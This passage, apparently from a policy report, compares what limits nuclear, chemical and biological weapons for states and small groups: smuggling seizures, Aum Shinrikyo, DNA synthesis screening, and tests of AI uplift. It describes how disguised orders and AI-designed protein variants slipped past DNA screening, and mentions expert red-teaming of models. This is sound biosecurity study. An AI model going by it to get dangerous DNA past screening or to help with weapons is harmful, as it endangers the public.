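|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Russia | 1.5 kg of uranium at 90% | 5% |
| July 1993 | Russia | 1.8 kg of uranium at 36% | 3% |
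| November 1993 | Russia | 4.5 kg of uranium at 20% | 4% |
| March 1994 | Russia | 3.0 kg of uranium at 90% | 11% |
| August 1994 | Germany | 0.36 kg of plutonium | 5% |
| December 1994 | Czech Republic | 2.7 kg of uranium at 88% | 10% |
| June 2003 | Georgia | 0.17 kg of uranium at about 89% | 0.6% |
| 2006 | Georgia | 0.08 kg of uranium at about 89% | 0.3% |

None of these seizures reached Category I. All the uranium in the table together contained about 8 kilograms of U-235, a third of a significant quantity. The purity is more worrying than the amounts, because several thieves had uranium at or close to weapons-grade and needed only more of it.

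The 1992 thief was an engineer at Luch, a Russian nuclear institute, who took the uranium home in small amounts over several months without the institute noticing. Police arrested him that October on suspicion of stealing equipment and found the uranium only afterwards. He had no buyer and was trying to find out whether a market existed. A court gave him three years' probation. In Lithuania the following year, police recovered 4.4 tonnes of smuggled beryllium, a metal used in X-ray tubes and aircraft parts, and found about 100 grams of HEU mixed in with some of the metal. The police had no evidence that the smugglers knew it was there.

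According to the IAEA, the last seizure of kilograms was in 1994. Security at Russian sites improved after that, partly with American money, and Russian nuclear workers became less desperate as the economy recovered. But smugglers may also have learned to carry only a sample. The IAEA says there were signs in some cases that the seized material came from a larger stock. Analysts who compared HEU seized in Bulgaria in 1999, France in 2001 and Moldova in 2011 thought all three samples probably had the same origin. Nobody has publicly identified the source or said how much is left.

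### Pelindaba and the Ebisawa case

On the night of 7 November 2007, two armed groups attacked Pelindaba, the South African research centre that stores highly enriched uranium from the country's dismantled nuclear weapons. One group reached an emergency control room and shot an employee, who survived. The group left after about 45 minutes. The other group exchanged fire with a guard and fled. Neither reached the uranium, and IAEA experts who visited two months later found no evidence that the attackers had threatened the sensitive nuclear areas. South African officials called the attack a burglary, while outside observers suspected that the attackers had inside help. Nobody has publicly established what the attackers wanted.

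Outside estimates put Pelindaba's stock at about 200 kilograms, more than ten times the weight of everything in the table. A single successful raid there could have taken more material than all the listed cases combined, so thirty years of gram-sized seizures are poor evidence about the chance of one large theft. Attacks on nuclear sites are rare, however. The Energy for Growth Hub counts 91 terrorist incidents against nuclear facilities and related targets between 1970 and 2020, including killings of engineers and bombings of power stations still under construction.

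The most recent prominent smuggling case sounds more alarming than the evidence warrants. In March 2026 an American court sentenced Takeshi Ebisawa, whom prosecutors call a leader in the Japanese yakuza, to 20 years in prison for trafficking nuclear material, drugs and weapons. *Foreign National Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison* (2026), from the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), says the material included uranium and "weapons-grade plutonium" from Burma. Ebisawa had told an undercover DEA agent that he had nuclear material to sell, and the agent introduced him to a supposed Iranian general. There was no Iranian buyer, although CBS News' *U.S. court convicts Japanese mafia leader for conspiring to traffic nuclear material* mentions Iran in its headline.

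His associates claimed to have more than 100 kilograms of uranium in the form of unenriched ore concentrate. An American laboratory tested two samples and found uranium, thorium and plutonium. The plutonium's mix of isotopes was weapons-grade, but prosecutors described the quantity only as detectable, which could mean a trace. Burma has no reactor that could have made plutonium, so it must have come from another country's nuclear programme. The authorities have not publicly explained how it reached Burma.

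### What an unreported theft could look like

Governments report to the IAEA's database voluntarily, and can report only the incidents they know about. Only 34 of the 145 participating countries reported anything in 2025. The IAEA says it does not know how many sales have succeeded, and a competent thief with a patient buyer would leave no record. Police caught many of the known sellers by posing as buyers. We therefore learn mostly about amateurs from the known cases, and some of the demand in those cases came from the police.

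Matthew Bunn has pointed out that in nearly all the known seizures of HEU and plutonium, nobody had noticed that the material was missing until the police found it. This is probably the most troubling fact in the record, because it means the owners' accounts were failing to detect thefts. Large plants also have trouble telling a theft from a measurement error. The US government's books for 1945 to 1996 show about 3.2 tonnes more HEU than it could find, which is over a hundred significant quantities. Most of the gap is probably due to waste, material stuck in pipes and bad measurements, especially in the early years. In 1965 inspectors could not account for roughly 100 kilograms of HEU at a fuel plant in Apollo, Pennsylvania, and some American officials came to suspect that Israel had it.

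However, more than thirty years have passed since the worst period for Russian nuclear security, and no terrorist group has used or convincingly displayed stolen fissile material. A group that bought enough for a bomb in 1993 would have had plenty of time to build one. Some stolen material may still be in a garage because the thief never found a buyer, which could easily have happened to the Luch engineer. The record fits a small number of undetected thefts fairly well, but it fits less well with a busy market supplying people who know how to use the material.

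### Could a group build a bomb from stolen material?

Bunn and Wier argue that a capable and well-organised group with enough nuclear material might be able to make a crude nuclear device from public information. They think sceptics are wrong to cite Iraq's failure despite its billions of dollars, because Iraq spent that money mainly on producing material, which a thief would not have to do. They add that terrorists might settle for one unreliable device in a truck, rather than the safe, reliable missile warhead that sceptics tend to imagine.

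Several American government studies since 1977 have reached the same conclusion, and in November 2001 the CIA judged that there was a real possibility al-Qaeda could develop a crude nuclear device. Joseph Biden, then a senator, asked the three American weapons laboratories whether terrorists who had the material could build a bomb, and they said yes. By his account, they then built a device using parts that anyone could buy legally, apart from the nuclear material, and brought it to a secure Senate hearing room. *No Real Terror A Bomb Threat* (Waterman, 2006) reports an estimate by two American scientists, Peter Zimmerman and Jeffrey Lewis, that a skilled team with highly enriched uranium (HEU) could build a bomb for less than $10 million.

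This is good evidence that the need for ordinary equipment and money would not stop a rich group. It is weaker evidence about skill, because the people who built Biden's device worked at weapons laboratories. Bunn and Wier also rely on the Nth Country Experiment, whose physicists designed a bomb on paper but never built one.

The groups that have tried give less reason for alarm. Al-Qaeda attempted to make nerve gas using its own members and reportedly concluded that it had wasted its effort and money. Bunn and Wier concede that neither al-Qaeda nor Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese sect, seems to have put together the abilities needed to make a nuclear bomb. But neither is known to have had the nuclear material, so their failures don't show what a group could do with it. Iraq had HEU in 1990, and its failure to make a bomb from it is some evidence against Bunn and Wier's view, although Iraq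 wanted a missile warhead and would not have accepted a bomb that could only be delivered by truck.

### Mueller's twenty barriers

Michael Levi's 2007 book *On Nuclear Terrorism* examines a nuclear terrorist plot as a whole, not just the bomb. The plotters have to get the material, move it, recruit people, build the device and deliver it without anyone talking or getting caught. A failure at any one of these steps may be enough to stop them. Levi concluded that defences can work well in combination even if each would fail on its own.

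The political scientist John Mueller turned this idea into a calculation. Mueller (2010), in *Atomic Obsession*, calls the likelihood of success "vanishingly small". He lists about twenty barriers, and Kwok, in a University of Ottawa paper, traces the steps back to Levi. Mueller supposes that a group has an even chance of getting past each barrier, which he considers generous. Its chance of passing all twenty is then

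(1/2)²⁰ = 1/1,048,576

or about one in a million. The result depends enormously on the number that goes in.

| Chance of passing each barrier | Chance of passing all twenty |
|---|---|
| 1 in 3 | 1 in 3.5 billion |
| 50% | 1 in a million |
| 80% | 1 in 87 |
| 90% | 1 in 8 |
| 95% | 1 in 3 |

Nobody has measured any of these chances, so the choice between the rows is a guess. The number of barriers also depends partly on how the plot is divided into steps. If Mueller had described the same plot in ten steps and kept even odds at each step, he would have got a chance of about one in a thousand.

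The multiplication also assumes that the barriers are independent, so that a group that has passed one is no more likely to pass the next. This is hard to believe. A group that has stolen enough HEU for a bomb is probably richer, better organised and better connected than most, which would also help it with later barriers. Suppose that one group in a hundred is very capable and passes each barrier 90 percent of the time, while the other ninety-nine pass each one slightly less than half the time. The average chance of passing the first barrier is still 50 percent. But the chance that a group picked at random passes all twenty is about one in 800, more than a thousand times Mueller's figure, and nearly all of that chance comes from the one capable group.

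Bunn objects that in security, failures are not independent and adversaries learn. They can also try again. Repeating the entire plot helps them little, since even a hundred attempts, each with a one-in-a-million chance, give a combined chance of about one in ten thousand. Retrying individual steps helps far more. With two tries at each barrier, the chance of passing it rises from 50 to 75 percent, and the chance of passing all twenty rises to about one in 315. With three tries at each, the chance of passing all twenty is about one in 14. Mueller could fairly answer that many failures lead to arrest and so allow no second try.

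Bunn built his own model in 2006, and his illustrative numbers gave a 29 percent chance of a nuclear terrorist attack within ten years. The Harvard political scientist Graham Allison (not the Allison of Allison and Herzog) had written in 2004 that an attack on the United States in the next decade was more likely than not. No such attack has happened. That counts against Graham Allison's forecast, but Bunn's figure implies about an even chance of two decades without an attack. Twenty years without one are therefore only about twice as likely if Mueller is right as if Bunn is.

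Mueller's arithmetic is a useful reminder that a plot made up of possible steps can still be very unlikely, but it is worth little as an estimate. Mueller also addresses a different question from Bunn and Wier, who assume that the group already has the material, whereas several of his barriers are about getting it. An attack could therefore be very unlikely overall and still quite plausible after a successful large theft. Their real disagreement is over the later steps, where the group needs skilled people, organisation and secrecy. If Mueller is right about those, fissile material is only the first of several bottlenecks.

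### Taking the material away

Treating material as the bottleneck implies keeping less of it, in fewer places. In 1994 the United States flew about 600 kilograms of HEU out of a poorly protected warehouse in Kazakhstan, with the Kazakh government's agreement. By far the largest reduction took place between 1993 and 2013, when Russia diluted 500 tonnes of HEU from its weapons programme and sold it as fuel for American power stations.

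A slower effort dealt with research reactors. The United States and Russia, which had supplied most of the fuel, took much of it back and helped convert the reactors to low-enriched uranium. In 2009 President Obama promised an international effort to secure all vulnerable nuclear material within four years (Bunn, 2009, *Reducing the greatest risks of nuclear theft & terrorism*). The effort missed that goal, but a series of summits between 2010 and 2016 led many governments to give up their stocks. By the early 2020s the American government reported that it had removed about 7 tonnes of weapon-usable material from other countries or confirmed its disposal, and that more than 100 reactors and other civilian plants had converted or shut down. About fifty countries had at least a kilogram of weapon-usable material in the early 1990s, and by 2018 NTI counted 22.

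Seven tonnes is only about half a percent of the HEU that remains in the world. But a thief would look for the weakest site, so clearing out a badly guarded one can reduce the risk of theft more than removing a much larger amount from a military vault. Ukraine gave up its last HEU in 2012, more than 200 kilograms in all, some of it from an institute in Kharkiv. Russian shells hit that institute ten years later, when any HEU there would have been very hard to guard properly.

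Nobody can count the thefts that these removals prevented, but the benefit does not depend on whether Bunn or Mueller is right. Halving the chance that a group gets the material halves the chance that its plot succeeds, whatever the odds at the other steps.

Progress in removing weapons-usable nuclear material has slowed. NTI still counted 22 countries with such material in 2023, most American cooperation with Russia on nuclear security ended after 2014, and South Africa has refused American requests to give up the highly enriched uranium at Pelindaba. Removing material without the owner's consent may require force. In March 2026 President Trump was considering sending special forces to seize Iran's enriched uranium, according to reports collected in the Stimson Center's *Nuclear Security News and Member Updates Roundup, March 2026* (2026).

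## Chemical and biological weapons

The claim that materials limit the spread of weapons has always been mainly about nuclear weapons, and it fits chemical and biological weapons much less well. The 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium that the United States flew out of Kazakhstan in 1994 sat in one warehouse. No government could remove the ingredients of chemical weapons that way, because factories all over the world use many of them to make plastics, pesticides, medicines and ink. Some of the bacteria that governments once turned into weapons live in soil.

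### Chemicals with other uses

Chemical weapons poison people. Mustard gas, which armies used in the First World War, burns the skin and lungs. Nerve agents such as sarin, which German chemists discovered in the 1930s, disable the muscles a person needs to breathe. Governments can do little to restrict chemistry that journals published decades ago, so they try to control the precursors, the chemicals used to make the weapons.

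The main treaty is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and has 193 members. It bans making or keeping any toxic chemical in order to harm people, whether or not the chemical is listed. Inspectors still need lists to know where to look, so the treaty sorts the most worrying chemicals into three lists, called schedules.

| Schedule | What it covers | Main rules |
|---|---|---|
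| 1 | Weapons agents such as sarin and mustard gas, and close precursors, with little or no civilian use | A country may hold one tonne in total, for research, medicine and protection |
| 2 | Toxic chemicals and precursors with modest civilian uses | Declarations and inspections, and no exports to countries outside the treaty |
| 3 | Chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, a First World War gas now used in plastics | Declarations for plants making more than 30 tonnes a year, and end-use assurances for exports outside the treaty |

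The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the inspections. The treaty has worked well for old stockpiles. In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents that members had declared.

Tracking materials works less well for chemical precursors than for fissile material. The IAEA can raise an alarm over a few kilograms of plutonium, but nobody could track industrial chemicals that closely. With much lower reporting thresholds, inspectors would get more reports from ordinary factories than they could handle, and a missing drum might only mean a leak or a wrong invoice. Chemists can also often make a precursor they lack from more common chemicals, whereas fissile material has no substitute.

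The treaty leaves most export decisions to governments. Some coordinate through the Australia Group, which has 42 countries and the European Union as members. It works much like the Nuclear Suppliers Group, but its lists cover precursors, equipment and disease agents. Australia called the first meeting in 1985, after UN investigators confirmed that chemical weapons were being used in the Iran-Iraq War. Iraq had bought much of what it needed through normal trade.

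### Iraq and Syria

Iraq's main chemical weapons site was called the State Establishment for Pesticide Production. Foreign companies, many of them West German, supplied equipment and precursors, which few governments required a licence to export when the programme began. Iraq later told UN inspectors that it had made nearly 4,000 tonnes of chemical agents. It used most of them against Iran, and in March 1988 a chemical attack by its aircraft killed between 3,200 and 5,000 people in the Kurdish town of Halabja. In 2005 a Dutch court convicted the businessman Frans van Anraat of complicity in war crimes for selling Iraq large amounts of a precursor.

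When supplier governments began restricting precursors in 1984, Iraq looked for other sellers and started building plants to make its own. It did the same with centrifuge parts, but the chemistry was much easier. The controls made the programme more expensive but came too late to stop it. Iraq's chemists were not especially good at making nerve agents. Their product was impure and did not keep well, but an army at war could still use it.

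Iraq's nuclear and chemical weapons programmes are useful to compare because the same government ran both. Saddam Hussein's bad management helped ruin the nuclear project, but his chemical weapons killed thousands of people. His urgent need for them in the war with Iran probably helped the chemical programme. Still, a badly run state with mediocre chemists was able to produce deadly chemical weapons, while it never built a nuclear bomb.

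Syria also began by importing chemicals. In 2014 the British government said that British companies had probably supplied chemicals in the 1980s that Syria used in its weapons programme. Export controls were stronger by the time of the Syrian civil war, but they still depended on officials recognising a suspicious sale. In January 2012 Britain approved licences to export industrial chemicals that could also be used as weapons precursors, but revoked them before anything left the country. In 2019 a Belgian court convicted three companies of shipping chemicals to Syria without the required licences.

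In August 2013 a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed hundreds of people, or more than 1,400 according to the American government. The United States threatened to bomb Syria, which then joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Ships took them out of the country by June 2014. But Syria had not given up everything. Sarin killed about 90 people in Khan Shaykhun in 2017. After Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, the OPCW said it suspected that more than 100 sites had been part of the programme.

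Syrian forces also used chlorine. OPCW investigators concluded that a Syrian helicopter had dropped it on Douma in 2018, killing 43 people. Industry makes tens of millions of tonnes of chlorine a year, partly to keep drinking water safe, so the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules don't include it. Chlorine is much less deadly than sarin, but material controls will not keep it from a government.

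Neither country ran short of any input for long. The main limit on their chemical weapons was how others reacted, including the threat of American bombing.

### Aum Shinrikyo

A private group has no army and has to hide from the police. The best-documented case is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect that was also interested in nuclear weapons. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2011) reconstructed its chemical and biological programmes in *Aum Shinrikyo*, partly from interviews with senior members. According to NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, some of those members were on death row, and earlier writers had paid far less attention to the biological work than to the chemical attacks or the sect's bizarre beliefs.

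Shoko Asahara founded Aum as a yoga school in 1984. In 1990 he and 24 followers ran for parliament, and all lost badly. Around then, the leaders began planning mass murder. By the mid-1990s, Aum had about 10,000 members in Japan and, by most estimates, hundreds of millions of dollars. It recruited science graduates, including Masami Tsuchiya, who had a master's degree in organic chemistry, and Seiichi Endo, who had studied virology. Companies the sect controlled bought chemicals and laboratory equipment legally. Japan had no law specifically against making sarin until April 1995, and the police were reluctant to investigate a registered religion.

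Tsuchiya started work on sarin in 1993 and had a small amount within months. Aum also built a factory near Mount Fuji to make 70 tonnes of it, but the factory leaked, made workers ill and never ran as planned. In June 1994 members released sarin from a smaller laboratory batch in the city of Matsumoto, where judges were about to rule against the sect in a land dispute. Eight people eventually died. The police suspected a local man whose wife was among the victims.

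On 1 January 1995 a newspaper reported that investigators had found chemical traces near Aum's compound, and the sect destroyed its stock of sarin. In March, expecting a police raid, members hurriedly made an impure batch and released it crudely on five Tokyo subway trains. Thirteen people died and more than 5,500 were injured, according to *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* (Zanders, 2016). Many who went to hospital had no physical signs of poisoning. By comparison, bombs that cost far less than a sarin factory killed more than 190 people on commuter trains in Madrid in 2004.

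Aum had the precursors, equipment, money and published chemistry, but it lacked engineers who could turn a laboratory process into a working factory, and it had no good way to release what it made. It also ran out of time. Danzig and colleagues found that police pressure badly disrupted the weapons work, even though the police were mostly investigating other things. Without the newspaper report, Aum might have attacked with more and purer sarin, so the death toll understates what the group could do.

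The biological programme began earlier, in 1990, and was much less successful. Aum tried to produce botulinum toxin, which causes paralysis, and the bacteria that cause anthrax. It released its preparations several times but caused no known deaths. When members sprayed their anthrax preparation from a building in Tokyo in 1993, neighbours complained about the smell. Scientists later tested a sample and identified a vaccine strain that was harmless to people.

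Aum did not have a dangerous strain, which looks like a shortage of material, but it also shows a lack of skill, because an experienced bacteriologist would have recognised the problem. Endo had trained to work with viruses, and most of the work involved bacteria. When Danzig presented the findings, he said that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", while a properly trained chemist can follow a recipe (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). He thought chemical weapons were more accessible to terrorists.

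The way Asahara ran the sect made things worse. His authority let Aum start expensive projects quickly, but he gave important jobs to people he trusted, who had little reason to tell him when a project was failing. Hymans found a similar pattern in badly run nuclear programmes.

Aum is only one case, so it is weak evidence for a general theory. Danzig and colleagues were still unsure why some of its biological work had failed, even after talking to the people who did it. A group that happened to recruit one good bacteriologist might have done better. The Islamic State later made crude mustard gas in Iraq, but it held a large city with a university, so it was more like a small state than like Aum.

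### Why inspectors cannot weigh bacteria

Nuclear accounting works because a given amount of plutonium stays the same, whereas living organisms reproduce. Somebody could take an invisible trace of an organism from a laboratory and grow more without reducing the laboratory's supply. Biology also has no equivalent of the significant quantity, because a small amount of a contagious disease can become a large amount on its own.

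Most of the organisms that worry governments occur in nature. Smallpox is the main exception. Doctors eradicated it by 1980, and the only declared stocks are in one American and one Russian laboratory, so guards and locks can protect them much as they protect plutonium. For other diseases, governments license the laboratories that keep dangerous strains, vet the staff and control some exports. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans the weapons but has no inspectors. Talks on an inspection system collapsed in 2001 after years of negotiation.

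Later that year somebody posted anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists. The letters infected 22 people and killed five, and cleaning the postal buildings cost more than $200 million, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an anthrax specialist at an army laboratory, who killed himself before prosecutors could charge him. A panel of the National Academy of Sciences later said that the scientific evidence alone did not settle the matter. If the FBI was right, locking outsiders out of the laboratory would not have prevented the attack, because the attacker already had access to the material and decades of experience in handling it.

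DNA synthesis has further weakened control over materials. Companies make DNA to order, and researchers routinely use it to study diseases and develop medicines. In 2002, scientists at Stony Brook University announced that they had made infectious poliovirus using DNA from a commercial supplier. The work took experienced virologists a long time, but a virus that laboratories can rebuild from a published sequence is no longer scarce in the way that enriched uranium is.

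### What the Soviet programme could not write down

If the material is that easy to get, the rarity of biological attacks needs another explanation. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons proliferation at George Mason University, thinks the main obstacles are skill and organisation. In her 2012 paper, *Barriers to Bioweapons*, she argues that the same obstacles constrained large state programmes, small ones such as South Africa's, and Aum. In a later book, also called *Barriers to Bioweapons*, she draws on archives and interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists, and describes biological weapons as slow to develop, expensive and usually disappointing, however much a government spends on them.

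Her argument starts from the fact that living things such as bacteria may behave differently when the tank, the water or the person in charge changes. A written procedure leaves out many of the small adjustments that an experienced worker makes without thinking. A laboratory can therefore develop a process that works and still be unable to transfer it to a factory. To transfer it, the people who developed the process need to work with those who will use it, and the organisation has to keep them long enough to train others.

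The Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, many of them under the cover of a civilian drug industry. A plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, received instructions for an anthrax weapon that military scientists had already developed elsewhere, together with some of the specialists who knew the work. The plant's staff still needed years to adapt the process. *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, a case study of a former production site in Kazakhstan, also finds that money, recipes and equipment were not enough without the staff's accumulated experience.

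Secrecy made the problem worse. Soviet managers divided the work so that few people knew what their colleagues were doing, which protected the programme from spies but also kept scientists from learning from one another. Ouagrham-Gormley thinks covert programmes generally have this problem. A terrorist group has to be even more secretive and usually has far fewer people to learn from.

This explains persuasively why the Soviet programme was inefficient, but the programme was not a failure. The Soviet Union could eventually produce anthrax by the tonne. In 1979 an accidental release from a military plant in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people downwind. "Disappointing" in the book mostly means that a programme took longer, cost more and delivered less than its leaders wanted. A terrorist might be satisfied with much less. Her evidence is therefore strongest against the idea that anyone can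 make a reliable weapon of mass destruction cheaply, and weaker against the possibility of a single attack that kills dozens of people.

### The reply from kits and automation

People who disagree with Ouagrham-Gormley usually say that biology is getting easier. Companies sell kits for procedures that once took a skilled technician, contract laboratories do experiments for a fee, and machines can run thousands of small tests automatically. PCR, which once required "golden hands", is now routine. *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?* (Adalja 2015), an infectious disease doctor's review of Ouagrham-Gormley's book, calls this the standard narrative. Adalja admits to having presented it countless times in lectures, with a caveat about tacit knowledge.

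Forecasts based on that narrative have a poor record. An American commission warned in 2008 that terrorists would probably use a weapon of mass destruction, most likely a biological one, by the end of 2013. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) recalls that, after Aum, several senior public figures predicted a mass-casualty attack within five or ten years. None of the predicted attacks happened. That is some evidence that the barriers were higher than the forecasters thought, although it may also mean that few terrorists wanted such weapons. Under either explanation, the next twenty years could be different.

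Earlier in 2026, according to the Hindustan Times, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory, which tested more than 36,000 mixtures for making a standard protein. Over six rounds, the cost of the ingredients fell from $698 to $422 per gram. People still had to keep the laboratory running. The task was also nearly ideal for a machine, because the laboratory could measure success quickly and repeat the test as often as needed.

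Ouagrham-Gormley argues, according to a podcast summary from George Mason University (2024), that new tools, including AI, create their own problems, which take new kinds of expertise to solve. She is right about new tools, but her point tends to become less true as tools mature. Few people who use a PCR machine today could repair one, and they rarely need to.

Kits and automation will probably lower the barrier to biological weapons unevenly, helping most at the beginning of a project, when the work looks most like ordinary biology. Companies make kits for tasks that many customers need. Medicine and agriculture need reliable ways to copy DNA or grow common bacteria, so those steps will keep getting easier. No legitimate customer needs the steps that are specific to a weapon, and no company is standardising them. Hiring a contract laboratory also involves outsiders who may ask what the work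 is for.

Wrong advice, as well as a lack of tacit knowledge, holds beginners back. Language models often gave wrong advice in a 2025 laboratory trial with novices, according to an analysis by SecureBio and RAND summarised in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. Better models could correct the advice sooner than they could give beginners hands-on laboratory practice.

### Checking DNA orders

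Governments cannot guard all the soil where pathogens live, but a fairly small number of companies make most synthetic DNA. In *synthesis screening*, these companies check both the order and the customer. Software first compares the ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a worrying match, the company looks into the buyer, the institution and the purpose before deciding whether to make the DNA.

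Many large suppliers already screen orders voluntarily through an industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Gammack, who heads a participating supplier, argues in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that the government should require all other suppliers to do the same. Screening costs money and delays orders, so a company that skips it can win business from one that screens. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* mentions a June 2026 open letter in which the heads of leading AI companies also asked for compulsory screening in the United States, which would cost their companies very little because suppliers would do the work.

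In the best-known audit of supplier screening, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), with the FBI's approval, sent 38 suppliers disguised orders for pieces of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 filled them. The researchers knew how screening worked and were trying to defeat it, so the result does not show how often suppliers miss undisguised orders, but a deliberate attacker is the person screening most needs to stop.

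There is no regular public record of how well suppliers perform. Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work, hopes that by 2030 more than 80 percent of suppliers will screen both orders and customers, and 90 percent will correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). The 80 percent goal suggests that some suppliers do not yet screen both. Sentinel Bio also wants to make it hard for a criminal to tell which supplier is weakest, which is a good reason for auditors to publish totals rather than names.

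AI has created a newer problem for screening. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and many different chains can fold into similar shapes and do similar jobs. Protein design software can therefore suggest a version of a known protein with a quite different sequence, which screening software that looks for familiar sequences may not recognise.

*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) tested whether DNA screening software catches AI-designed variants of hazardous proteins. The team, led by Microsoft researchers, worked with four DNA synthesis companies and generated more than 75,000 variants. The software did not catch them consistently, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*. The researchers and companies then wrote patches and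 distributed them before publication. In a second trial, the updated tools caught 97 percent of the variants that the team considered most dangerous, as Donlon reported for an engineering news site.

The study was done entirely on computers. Nobody made the proteins, so nobody knows how many of the variants, including the 3 percent that the patched software missed, would still have been harmful. An attacker would have to find that out in a laboratory, where skill would again be a limit. The study does establish that screening software needs regular updates, as antivirus software does. It also gives a fairly good reason to test such tools before criminals do.

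### The rules in late 2026

Until recently no major government legally required every DNA supplier to screen. In 2024 the United States published a framework that, from April 2025, would have bound buyers with federal research money (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*). The Trump administration ordered a replacement in May 2025 and issued it on 5 November 2026, fifteen months late.

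NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the new policy in detail. Researchers with federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. To get certified, a supplier has to:

- screen orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified;
- check who its customers are;
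- report suspicious orders;
- keep records for at least eight years.

The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. A new machine must normally refuse any job that verified software has not approved. NIST will send test orders to suppliers rather than rely on their assurances. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

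The policy's biggest gap is that it covers only federally funded buyers. Privately funded laboratories and individuals can buy from anyone, and a supplier that serves only them has little reason to pay for screening. Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could extend the rules to sales that involve no federal money. A future president could also revise the policy, and NIST has no guaranteed budget for its new work.

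American biosecurity experts have mostly welcomed the new US rules on synthetic DNA, with reservations. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王方, 2026) relays comments from three of them, first reported in *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thought the rules would make misuse harder but found some of the wording vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that there are other ways to alter an organism's DNA. She would put more money into vaccines and hospital preparedness, which also help against natural epidemics.

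Britain has had only voluntary screening guidance since 2024. In August 2026 ministers were considering a screening law, according to people familiar with the plans quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons*. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening compulsory across the European Union. Screening is a small part of the proposed law, which is mainly meant to help European companies compete. An Austrian parliamentary committee was still debating the proposal on 7 October 2026, according to OTS's *EU-Ausschuss des Bundesrats* (2026), and the European Parliament had not finished considering it either.

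National screening rules have limited effect in a global market. About 34 percent of the world's DNA suppliers are in China, according to ChinaTalk, which calls for putting screening on the agenda of American talks with Beijing. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt American standards without a treaty, to keep selling to American customers. This has a decent chance of working for large exporters, but companies with only local customers would have no reason to change.

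Screening DNA orders is worthwhile even if skill is the main barrier to biological weapons. Someone with the skill may still need the DNA, and screening their order can alert the authorities before any harm is done. But screening covers only one route to the material, and governments have no similar check for organisms that people can find in nature.

### Three weapons and five inputs

Materials are the clearest bottleneck for a small group that wants a nuclear weapon. In the other cases, skill and organisation are more of a limit.

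The table below sums up the comparison. The entries for small groups rest on very few cases, and on Aum more than any other. The table also understates how much a state's choices matter, since most industrial countries could make chemical weapons if they wanted to.

| Input | Nuclear | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Very scarce and heavily guarded | Partly controlled, but many precursors have large civilian markets | Often found in nature and able to multiply, with smallpox the main exception |
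| Equipment | Specialised and costly if the builder makes its own material | Mostly ordinary chemical equipment, some of it under export controls | Mostly ordinary laboratory and industrial equipment, some of it under export controls |
| Explicit knowledge | Basic physics public, detailed engineering secret | Largely public | Much of the science public, weapons work mostly secret |
| Tacit knowledge | Important for making material and building a weapon | Important for large-scale production and release | Important at nearly every stage |
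| Organisation | A large, long project for a state | Manageable for a state, difficult for a group in hiding | Needs people who stay and share what they learn, which secrecy discourages |
| **Scarcest for a state** | Equipment for making fissile material, and the skill and organisation to run it | No input for long, in Iraq and Syria | Tacit knowledge, and an organisation that can pass it on |
| **Scarcest for a small group** | Material | Production skill, and time before the police notice | Tacit knowledge |

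## Tests of how much AI models help

If a lack of skill holds back most people who want chemical or biological weapons, the effect of AI depends on how much of that skill a model can supply. Researchers have tried to measure this uplift with several kinds of test, each covering only some of the five inputs. They use safer substitutes because they cannot let volunteers attempt a real weapon.

| Method | What it tests | What it leaves out |
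|---|---|---|
| Question sets | Explicit knowledge | Practical skill, equipment, material and organisation |
| Expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from a model | Explicit knowledge, including advice on planning | Whether a less skilled person could get the same advice and use it |
| Trials of written plans | Explicit knowledge, and people's ability to get it from a model | Carrying out the plan |
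| Laboratory trials | Explicit and tacit knowledge together | Material, equipment and organisation, which the researchers provide |

### Question sets

Question sets are the easiest tests to repeat, because a developer can give every new model the same questions. In ProtocolQA, a common set, each question describes a published laboratory procedure with a step changed or removed, and the model has to say how to correct the result. The version in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) has 82 multiple-choice questions. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the non-profit SecureBio, is harder. Its 322 questions are about experiments that have gone wrong, which virologists normally learn to fix through laboratory work.

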